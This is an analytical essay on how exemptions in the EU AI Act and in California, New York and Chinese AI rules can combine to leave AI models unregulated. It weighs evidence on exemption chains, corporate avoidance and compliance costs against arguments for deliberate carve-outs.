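# How separate exemptions in AI law can combine into unregulated deployment, and whether rules can be checked for it

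## How exemptions in AI law work and how they can combine

An exemption, or carve-out, frees an activity, person or product from some or all of the duties a law would otherwise impose. Laws on artificial intelligence contain many of them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts scientific research, private use and military systems, and imposes fewer duties on people who publish their software openly. California and New York have each passed a law aimed at the largest AI developers, and neither applies to models below a set threshold of computing power. Taken individually, most of these exemptions have sensible reasons behind them.

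A single AI model can qualify for several exemptions, either at once or one after another as it moves from the laboratory to the public. It may then reach the public with nobody required to test it or take responsibility for it. Two or more exemptions form an exemption chain when they combine to leave unregulated an outcome that legislators meant to cover. People disagree about how serious this problem is and whether to address it with tighter drafting, broad standards that judges apply, or the kind of systematic checking that engineers use on software.

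### Who owes what, and when

A regulatory duty falls on a certain kind of actor, concerns a certain kind of product and begins with a certain event. The AI Act is the fullest example. Legislators last amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks those changes in the text. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Most of the provider's duties begin with *placing on the market*, which means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A free download can count, because the definition doesn't require payment.

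A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

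A provider's legal duties depend on what it supplies. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains these duties for software developers. Systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing are generally "high-risk", and their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms before selling it. Providers of general-purpose models must mainly produce documents: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

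Exemptions can appear in any part of this structure. Some are in the scope clause and remove all of the law's duties, while others remove only one or two. Exemptions inside definitions are the easiest to overlook. New York's RAISE Act has sections headed "Scope" and "Exceptions" in the New York State Senate text, but one of its more consequential omissions is in the definition of a frontier model. The original bill covered "distilled" models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them from that definition.

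A legal duty arises only when all of its conditions are met. Adding an exemption can therefore only narrow the set of cases where the duty applies, unless the drafters also add a condition that restores it.

### The common carve-outs and the reasons for them

**Research and testing.** The AI Act has two separate exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development on any model before its release, except tests in real-world conditions. The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. In recital 25 of the text printed by the Council of the EU, they wrote that the Act should support innovation and respect freedom of science. A practical argument for the second exemption is that most experimental models are never released,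 and developers would run fewer experiments if they had to document each model as if it were a product.

California reaches a similar result through its definition of "deploy." SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment. Without that clause, a developer would have to publish its report by the time it sent the model to outside safety testers, which would make their testing much less useful.

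**Private use.** In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, the legal scholars Jorge Constantino and Tina van der Linden (2025) defend the EU's exemption for private use on grounds of proportion. They argue that to enforce AI rules inside people's homes, the state would have to intrude on privacy to a degree that the harm rarely justifies. Older laws make similar exceptions. EU data protection law lets people keep an address book, and copyright law lets them make copies at home. The exemption covers only the person using the AI system, so the provider's obligations stay the same.

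**Open release.** To release a model openly, a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and change it. In recital 102, the legislators credited open software with contributing to research and offering "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy" (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). While the Act was under negotiation, open-source developers made a broader case in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper hosted by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. They argued that safe and accountable AI depends on reproducible, transparent science, and that open development lets newcomers compete with large firms.

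The EU AI Act's open-source exemption is narrower than its reputation suggests. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the open-source provisions "are not blank cheques". An open-source *system* loses its exemption if it is high-risk, prohibited by the Act, or of a kind that must disclose that it is AI, such as a chatbot. An open general-purpose *model* is exempt only from certain transparency duties, on the theory that publishing the weights and architecture already discloses much of what the paperwork would contain. Even that relief ends when the model poses systemic risk, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*. Constantino and van der Linden read the Act as exempting open general-purpose models from this whole group of duties, even when they pose systemic risk, but the article on those duties does not support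 that reading.

**Size and revenue.** Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites an estimate that making some systems comply with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. The EU still regulates small firms but treats them more lightly. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026, recital 6), extended measures for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm definition, so that growth would not suddenly expose them to the full rules. In California, by contrast, only developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The legislature's stated aim was to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller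 companies behind the frontier".

**Training compute.** The same finding explains California's compute threshold. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Under the AI Act, models above 10²⁵ are presumed to pose systemic risk. The number of operations is a proxy for capability that a developer can estimate before training starts. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and to consider whether a developer can know in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation "may be needed at that time".

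**National security.** The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and recital 24 adds that international law is the better framework for weapons and warfare. In a 2020 case on telecommunications data, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty clause does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Constantino and van der Linden conclude from this that the legislators could have included security systems and chose not to. Under the recital, if a police force uses a military system for civilian law enforcement, the Act applies again and the force must make sure the system complies.

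### The same carve-outs elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue line, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's law, it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The act also covers only models with some link to the state, which MultiState thinks could help it survive a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert.

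China's example differs because the law controls exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, reports 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

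AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but exempts access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers is also exempt. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft as distinguishing between transferring a technology and providing access to it. These exemptions would make no sense in a law meant to protect users, but this one is meant to keep know-how inside the country. Foreign users of an app do not obtain the model, and technology that is already public can no longer be kept in. In the EU, as Hermanns and colleagues point out, offering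 a general-purpose model through a programming interface is an ordinary way to place it on the market.

| Carve-out | EU AI Act | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Systems and models solely for scientific research and development | New York: universities engaged in academic research; Empire AI |
| Testing before release | Development and testing before market release, except in real-world conditions | California: giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it |
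| Private use | People using AI for purely personal purposes | California and New York: the duties fall on developers, not users |
| Openness | Open-source systems, unless high-risk, prohibited or under disclosure duties; less paperwork for open models without systemic risk | China (draft): technology already public through open-source releases or papers |
| Size | Lighter treatment for small and mid-sized firms, which stay within the Act | California and New York: developers with revenue of $500 million or less escape the heavier duties |
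| Compute | No presumption of systemic risk at or below 10²⁵ operations | California and New York: models at or below 10²⁶ operations |
| State and security | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | California: risks from lawful activity of the federal government |
| Remote access | No carve-out | China (draft): access through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

### Three ways of combining

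Two exemptions can apply at once and together remove more duties than either does alone. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the safety framework requirement. If it lends its frontier model to another company mainly for evaluation, it is also exempt from the transparency report, because the loan does not count as deployment. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must still report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the transparency report is required once the developer offers the model for ordinary use.

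A model's legal status can also change from one stage to the next. A European laboratory might build a model purely for research, under the research exemption, and later publish it under an open licence, where the open-release provisions apply. Under Recital 25, the duty to comply returns if research leads to a system on the market, but the recital leaves open how much of that duty remains if a second exemption then applies.

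This has precedents outside AI. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler imported a vehicle into the United States as a passenger car to avoid an import tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under less strict environmental rules. Customs officials and environmental regulators would each have seen a vehicle that fitted the category they were checking. The precedent is only suggestive. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on older cases from other fields because they had little documented conduct of this kind under the AI Act to draw on.

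Third, different actors can divide the work so that the duty applies to none of them. Under New York's final text, if a university trained a frontier model for academic research and a company with no frontier model of its own then distilled a smaller one from it, the university would be exempt and the company's model would fall outside the definition. A university training run on that scale would be unusual today, so the gap is mainly theoretical for now. The original bill would have narrowed it by covering distilled models. Both states count affiliates' revenue, which stops a company from avoiding the rules by splitting itself into small pieces, but this doesn't address unrelated parties who each do part of the work.

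Some combinations of exemptions are not chains. For example, someone who runs an open-source photo sorter at home benefits from both the open-release and private-use exemptions, and no legislator meant to prevent that. Calling a combination a chain requires a judgment about the law's purpose, and people who agree on what a statute says may still disagree about its purpose.

A chain can also form without bad faith or planning. For example, a researcher publishes a model, a hobbyist adapts it, and a third person puts it to use, and each of them has read the rules correctly. Other chains can involve *avoision*, which is conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues limit the term to behaviour that obeys the letter of the AI Act, runs against its intent and saves the firm money.

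### The comparison with software

Security engineers have long dealt with a similar pattern. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. Many are minor. An attacker usually gains little from reading a few bytes of private memory, or from running code inside a sealed-off part of a web browser. But those bytes may contain what the attacker needs to run the code, and a third flaw may let the attacker escape the sealed-off part and take control of the machine. Engineers call this an exploit chain, and a team that grades flaws one at a time and postpones fixing the minor ones can miss it.

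The security technologist Bruce Schneier applied the idea to law. Yew and colleagues credit him with comparing vulnerabilities in computer code to loopholes in legal codes, and with describing tax lawyers and accountants as an industry of hackers who look for them. In one of his examples, Japan stretched a single exemption a long way by killing about 330 whales a year for "research" under a scientific exemption in the international rules. The analogy is more useful for combinations of exemptions. An exemption, unlike a bug, is usually there on purpose, and its defenders can explain why, but anyone who wrote or reviewed the individual exemptions may not have planned or reviewed how several could be used together. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because a judge can ask what the legislature was trying to do, while a computer executes whatever the code permits.

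## The case that combined exemptions leave a real gap

People who expect firms to combine exemptions point first to the financial incentives. Complying with the AI Act could add as much as 17% to the cost of developing an affected system, according to an estimate cited by Yew and colleagues, and the heaviest fines for breaking it reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to look for a way to satisfy the Act's text that costs less than what legislators intended. Several small gaps used together would work as well for the firm as one large gap, and legislators are less likely to have noticed them.

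### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sorted the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes. A firm can try to stay outside the law's scope, where it has no duties. It can fit its product into an exemption, which removes some or all of the duties. Or it can accept that the law applies and aim for a lighter category, for example by presenting its product as not high-risk or by acting as a deployer instead of a provider.

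A strategy qualified for inclusion only if it met all three conditions for avoision: it had to comply with the letter of the law, go against the Act's intent and be economically worthwhile for the firm. These conditions rule out both plain lawbreaking and clever schemes that no company would pay for.

Their example of a gap in scope is a "human veneer", where software only gives advice and a person formally takes the decision. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to work with some degree of autonomy, so the provider can argue that the software is not legally an AI system. The person affected may be no safer, because decision-makers tend to rely too heavily on such advice and pass on its errors. They propose that EU lawmakers state that these arrangements remain within scope.

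The research exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research and development, so a company could label its work as research while knowing that some of the data or models it produces will probably end up in its products. Technical standards could add criteria that limit the exemption to its original purpose.

In the example for categories, which comes from education, a system built for schools is generally classed as high-risk, while a general-purpose model carries fewer duties even if schools use it heavily. The provider therefore gains by describing the product as general-purpose, with teaching as one of many uses. Here Yew and colleagues suggest that independent third parties should assess the risk, so that the outcome depends less on how a firm describes its product.

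### What changes when the tiers are joined

The paper lists about fifteen strategies, one at a time. Fifteen strategies make 105 pairs and 455 sets of three. Most of those combinations would be pointless or self-contradictory, but someone has to examine them to find the ones that work.

The test about intent also fails when exemptions combine. A university that openly publishes a research model is doing what the legislators hoped for, and so is a company that downloads the model and builds a product on it. Neither step is avoision, so a list of avoisive strategies leaves out both. Yet together they may bring a model into wide use without anyone having to produce the documentation that the Act normally requires. A reviewer who compares each step with the law's purpose, but doesn't look at the sequence, will approve both.

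A step in one tier can also open an exemption in another, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter recounts in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that earlier drafts treated any system built for a listed sensitive area as high-risk. The final version lets the provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision.

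Suppose a company builds a tool that checks university applications for missing documents and organises the rest for an admissions officer, then releases it under an open licence. Education is a listed area, so the tool would ordinarily be high-risk, which would bar it from using the open-source exemption. If the company concludes that the tool only does preparatory work, neither the high-risk duties nor that bar applies. This may be a good result if the company's assessment is correct. If the assessment is wrong, it causes what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which both protections fail at once because both depended on it.

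A system that profiles people cannot take this route, because it stays high-risk whatever its provider concludes. Wachter would go further and add third-party assessment and external audits.

Roles can combine too. Yew and colleagues describe a provider that defines its system's intended purpose narrowly, so that customers who go beyond it take over the provider's duties. Separately, they describe a deployer that makes only light technical changes, to avoid "substantially modifying" the system and becoming a provider. If two such firms do business with each other, each has a reason to say that the other must do the testing. The Act assigns the duties to whoever changes a high-risk system's purpose or substantially modifies it, but the firms may disagree about what the purpose was. Under EU data protection law, Microsoft similarly deflected responsibility for giving students information about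 their data by arguing that their school was responsible.

### Research that becomes a product

The research exemption has drawn the most sustained criticism. In a 2023 paper, written while the Act was still a proposal, Stockholm University law professor Liane Colonna argued that the proposal did not account for how modern research spans many disciplines and many public and private organisations. She argued that this created openings for regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting gaps between rules to end up under the lighter ones. Her abstract, printed in Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), describes public or private actors using the exemption "as a shield". Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), who edited the volume that published the paper, *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, explain that companies with private aims would collaborate with public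 institutions and so benefit from an exemption that exists to protect public goods such as innovation and knowledge.

Colonna was writing about a draft, but the final text has the same difficulty. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, point out that the research exemption covers a system only if it was both built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Purposes change during a project, and it can be hard to prove what a team originally intended. Some funding agencies require a university to have a company as a partner before anyone knows whether the work will have a use. EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research that would settle such cases.

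In their clearest examples, the exemption does not apply, such as when a hospital's research unit develops a tool to diagnose lung cancer and the hospital uses it in routine care. They are less sure whether a model developed purely for research loses its exempt status retroactively if the team later finds it commercially valuable. The Act does not answer this directly.

Meszaros and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which a developer splits one diagnostic platform into three systems, declares one for testing in real-world conditions, and keeps the other two in the laboratory under the exemption for work before release. The approvals and patient consent would then cover only the declared system, although the other two could benefit indirectly from the same test. They consider such schemes unlikely to succeed, because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU, and they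 warn that anyone who tried one would probably be breaking the law. Their proposed remedy is to clearly define "real-world conditions", a term the Act leaves undefined.

In *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, connected the research exemption to open release. He observed that a developer can produce a model for academic purposes and publish it under an open licence, and others can then use it commercially. He called this a loophole that lets a model evade safety rules the EU itself thought necessary. Castro spends most of the article arguing that the Act will make open-source development harder, so he had little reason to exaggerate how easy the Act is to escape.

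The effect of the combination depends on which duties each exemption removes:

| Position of the developer | Does the public get the model? | What the developer owes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research exemption alone | No | Nothing |
| Open release alone, no systemic risk | Yes | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Research exemption, if it outlasts an open release | Yes | Nothing |

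The last row shows the chain. Research status normally requires the model to stay in research, and open release normally leaves two duties in place. A developer that could keep its research status after publication would avoid both the restriction and the duties. Whether the Act allows this is a question of interpretation that Castro doesn't pursue. He also doesn't discuss the company that then uses the model. If that company sells a high-risk system under its own name, it is the system's provider and must test it, wherever the underlying model came from. The gap is therefore largest for products that are not high-risk, because the duties on the model are most of what the Act requires for them.

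A similar route may begin with the military exemption. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that the line between military and civilian AI is becoming "increasingly blurred". He notes that some European companies develop military AI and also supply law enforcement, which has its own exemptions under the Act. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a police force that takes over a military system to make sure the system complies.

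### Exemptions that firms declare for themselves

Most of these exemptions need no official approval. A laboratory doesn't apply for research status, and a developer that publishes its weights doesn't ask an official to confirm that its licence qualifies. They go ahead without meeting the requirements that would otherwise apply.

Outsiders may learn little about how a provider decided that its system is not high-risk. A provider that has assessed its own system as low-risk can put it on the market without waiting for anyone to approve the assessment. Wachter calls this "quite uncommon for the EU", which usually prefers central approval. The Act has a public database of AI systems, but, as she described the text in 2024, the risk assessment and its methodology are not public. National authorities can request the documentation, but they may lack the time and staff to do so systematically or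 to check its accuracy.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) makes a similar complaint about openly released models in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, a guest opinion article on the European affairs site Euro Prospects. A provider declares that its model is open-source and that its training compute falls below the threshold. In his view, neither the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) nor the national authorities can independently verify these claims. He also doubts that firms can be relied on to police themselves. EU data protection law takes much the same approach, and eight years after it took effect, nearly three-quarters of data protection professionals in the EU believed that an investigation would find their own company in violation.

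It is hard for a regulator to check whether a firm properly relied on a single exemption, and harder to check a chain of them. The visible sign of an exemption is usually a missing document, which looks the same whether the firm was exempt or negligent. In a chain, the relevant facts are also spread across several parties. The laboratory knows why it built the model, the person who published an adapted version knows what changed, and the company using it knows what it is for. A regulator who questions any one of them may get an honest and complete answer and still not discover that nobody tested the model for its present use. To see the chain, the regulator would have to question all three, and would need some reason to suspect that they were connected.

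### Vehicles, whales and seeds

Because the AI Act is new, the argument relies on older laws. The best precedent for a chain of exemptions is the vehicle that Yew and colleagues attribute to Chrysler.

In their account, Chrysler designed a small vehicle for the 2001 model year with a distance between the wheels that let it count as a light truck under the environmental rules, which were less demanding for trucks than for passenger cars. That choice exposed it to the import tax on light trucks. Chrysler avoided the tax by importing the vehicle with rear seats and seatbelts, which made it count as a passenger car at the border, and then removing them.

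Normally, a company that wanted the truck's environmental treatment had to pay the truck's import tax, and one that wanted the car's tax treatment had to meet the car's environmental standard. Changing the vehicle between the two inspections let a company avoid both the tax and the standard. This worked because officials classified the vehicle at two different times and nobody required the classifications to match. A rule that fixed one classification for both purposes, or that ignored parts the importer planned to remove, would have prevented it.

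Other records suggest that this account may merge the histories of two companies. The Chrysler vehicle appears to be the PT Cruiser, which CBS News reported that regulators accepted as a truck because Chrysler had flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable. Light trucks had to average only 20.7 miles per gallon and the PT Cruiser got 27, so each one Chrysler sold raised its truck average and helped offset SUVs that got 15. The Autopian quotes a trade-press story in which a Chrysler spokesman confirmed in 2002 that fuel-economy averaging was the main advantage of classifying the car as a truck.

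The import steps closely match a case against Ford. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, US officials accused Ford of putting sham rear seats in the Transit Connect vans it shipped from Turkey between April 2009 and March 2013, to make customs officers treat the vans as passenger vehicles. Automotive Dive reports that the duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans. Ford had the seats removed as soon as the vans cleared customs.

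Ford won at first in the Court of International Trade. A federal appeals court found that the seats were an "artifice", and the Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford settled for $365 million in 2024 without admitting liability. About half was unpaid duty and the rest was penalties.

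If the histories are separate, each half of the chain has a real precedent, but the complete chain is only an illustration. The outcomes also complicate the argument. Ford imported hundreds of thousands of vans before its gap closed, but judges disagreed about whether its conduct was lawful, and the matter was not settled until eleven years after the last imports. Chrysler's route ended when regulators began to set fuel-economy requirements by a vehicle's "footprint", its wheelbase multiplied by the width between its wheels. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reported that the PT Cruiser would no longer have qualified as a truck after the change.

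Ford had to present its vans at the border and declare what they were, which gave customs officials something to examine. A laboratory that relies on the AI Act's research exemption makes no such declaration.

Japan's "research" whaling relied on only one exemption, the one for research, but that is the one that matters most for AI. Yew and colleagues contrast it with the defence for experimental use in US patent law. Several defendants have tried to apply that defence to activities that brought in revenue, and failed. The limits of a research exemption can therefore hold if a court examines what the person claiming it was actually doing.

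Seed producers avoided an EU law on genetically modified crops by changing their methods. The EU strictly regulates plants altered with recombinant DNA techniques, which make targeted changes to genes. Over two decades it approved only one application to plant such a crop, as the law professor Dan Burk recounts in *Perverse Innovation* (2015). Producers instead exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change genes at random, and sold the plants that had useful traits. Those plants faced "essentially no regulation", Burk writes, although they too are genetically modified in any ordinary sense. Growers had to withdraw some of them because they contained raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide.

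Burk sees little evidence that the regulated crops were dangerous, so his example concerns a rule that may have led producers to switch from a safer method to a riskier one. He doubts that closing formal loopholes one by one will ever work. He would prefer to borrow a doctrine from patent law, under which a competitor who replaces part of an invention with a known substitute still infringes the patent. A similar standard in other fields would deny any benefit to a firm that merely swaps one known technique for another, while still rewarding real innovation. It would have to cover sequences of steps as well as single substitutions to deal with chains.

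### How much avoidance has anyone found?

The main objection is that this is mostly theory. If firms have such strong reasons to behave like this, we would expect to see some of them doing it, but Yew and colleagues have few documented cases under the AI Act to draw on. They also accept that courts may interpret the Act in ways that make some of the strategies they describe implausible.

Part of the answer is timing. According to Cerqueira Da Costa, the AI Office was due to begin enforcement only in August 2026, and national authorities a year later. Few companies would go to much trouble to avoid rules that nobody was enforcing yet. Self-declared exemptions are also hard to observe, but relying on that argument is dangerous because it would excuse a lack of evidence forever. It is better to ask what has come to light so far.

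The most specific figures from 2026 concern openly released models from China. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of them use permissive licences, only 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and 88% are accessible in the EU. He presents this as a gap between the models and the legal definition of open source. That reading is doubtful because the open-model exemption requires a developer to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, while the summary of training content is a separate duty. The exemption doesn't remove that duty, so a provider that has to publish the summary and doesn't is breaking the law. The figures may point to widespread non-compliance, but they don't show firms lawfully using an exemption against its purpose.

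He also describes how Meta declined to release certain Llama models officially in the EU because complying with data protection law was not worth the cost. People in the EU can still easily get them elsewhere. As with a chain of exemptions, Europeans use a model that its developer has not offered to them. But no exemption was involved, and staying out of a market is a lawful response to regulation. He argues that regulators have almost no leverage over developers with no assets or revenue in the EU.

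Yew and colleagues offer two further signs. The first is that companies already market AI products to schools while describing the technology as general-purpose, as the education example would predict. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do that, and the products don't show whether the Act influenced the description. The second, stronger sign is that datasets released only for research sometimes end up in commercial products, occasionally on purpose, which critics call "data laundering". This is the same movement from research to product that Castro described for models, and it was happening before the AI Act existed.

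None of these sources documents a model that fell outside the AI Act's duties by moving from one exemption to another. Meszaros and colleagues worked only from legal texts and hypothetical scenarios, and gathered no data on what developers do. They propose a formal process for deciding when a system has moved from research into real-world use, and transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. Both would help to supply that data, because regulators would have a record of when one exemption ended and could check which duties, if any, then applied.

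## The case that carve-outs are deliberate and overreach is the greater danger

Legislatures leave most activities unregulated, usually on purpose, so even a complete record of who relied on which exemption wouldn't show whether anything had gone wrong. People who see the carve-outs as deliberate accept that exemptions can combine, but they deny that a path to deployment with no legal duties is a flaw in itself. They worry more about how officials would use the powers needed to close every such path.

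### What legislators meant to leave alone

Article 1 of the AI Act, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, lists measures to support innovation, with a particular focus on smaller companies, alongside the rules on market surveillance and enforcement. Supporting smaller companies is therefore part of the Act's purpose, and has to be considered when judging whether a chain of exemptions defeats that purpose.

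Other laws still apply to exempt activity. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, point out that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, applies to all AI systems and to everyone along the supply chain. In 2013, long before the AI Act, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine. A person harmed by a model that had passed through several exemptions could likewise sue. But as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, no public authority enforces tort law. The victim has to notice the harm, work out who caused it and bring the case, after the damage is done.

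The legislators also amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old one risked classing too many systems as high-risk, and softened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, and here the legislators took open release into account. If users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. Under recital 12, what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released it.

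Legislators sometimes chose the stricter option. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final deal reinstated the duty to register a system in the EU database even when its provider considers it exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators had evidently considered whether that exemption should also remove the public record of the system, and decided against it.

### What compliance costs

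Hacker and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on costs, from 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. The online bank N26 reported that one assessment required by the Act overlaps by about 90% with rules that German banks already follow. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, would rather register its systems than keep "20 or 50" documents up to date. The head of a health technology firm said a start-up building high-risk products has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with a chief technology officer. Some companies avoid high-risk systems altogether, even when they lose business as a result. Customers also tend to choose large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply.

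The legislators conceded in recital 2 of the amending law that the burden had been "heavier than expected". They blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, so part of the burden came from uncertainty rather than from the duties themselves.

In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the trade association ACT, which represents small developers, welcomed the changes but maintained that gaps remain. In an ACT survey, nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. The UK is outside the EU, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the AI Act.

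Most of this evidence is about preparation. The law firm Arthur Cox's note *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* says the high-risk duties for areas such as employment and education now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Hacker and colleagues chose participants for variety, not to represent all firms, and the German AI Association supported the study. The interviews make a good case that small firms will bear a disproportionate share of the burden, but they can't establish how large that share will be.

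They also contain some evidence for the other side. A few companies were already using distinctions that the Act doesn't recognise to make their products look less exposed to regulation. Others were deliberately delaying compliance until there was someone to enforce it. Neither tactic combines exemptions, but both suggest that firms respond to unclear rules strategically as well as cautiously.

### What open release is worth

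*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) groups the benefits of publishing a model's weights under transparency, research, adoption and the spread of power. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Security teams can use it to look for vulnerabilities without depending on a few suppliers. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models and so has an interest in the question.

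The research benefit of open release is the easiest to demonstrate, because some safety work is impossible without a model's weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that researchers with full access can mount stronger attacks on a model and study its inner workings more thoroughly. A rule that discouraged open release could therefore reduce independent testing, which people worried about exemption chains want more of.

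Some evidence suggests that open models can also be cheaper to run. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks on several models. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $712, against $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest closed models. Before July 2026, GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model by only about five points on the index built from those benchmarks. But openness doesn't guarantee a low price, since Kimi K3, another Chinese model presented as open, cost $2,437.

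The wider economic benefit is harder to establish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before, but acknowledges that few studies examine what advanced open models contribute to the economy.

The case for openness also weakens as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, but the report makes this point only about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that a developer can't take back published weights, see who uses them or stop someone from stripping out the safeguards. An exemption that is sensible for most open models may therefore be a bad one for the few at the frontier, which is roughly where the AI Act's exemption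 ends.

### How publishing a paper can bring a researcher under the Act

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the research exemptions are too narrow and too uncertain for ordinary academic work, whereas critics usually complain that they are too generous. Machine-learning researchers commonly publish their code and models with their papers, and major conferences encourage it. On Wernick and Meding's reading, the exemptions stop protecting researchers once they publish this material.

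Suppose a university team builds a system that ranks job applications, writes a paper about it and puts a working demonstration online. Recruitment is a high-risk area. A model with a user interface counts as an AI system, even though a model by itself may not, so the demonstration probably qualifies. Anyone in the EU can use it, and it can be on the market even if it's free. If the release counts as part of a "commercial activity", the team has become a provider.

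None of the exemptions clearly covers the team. The scientific research exemption doesn't mention placing a system on the market, the testing and development exemption ends once a system is placed there, and the open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

The research exemption for general-purpose models also applies only before release, and an open licence removes only some of the remaining duties.

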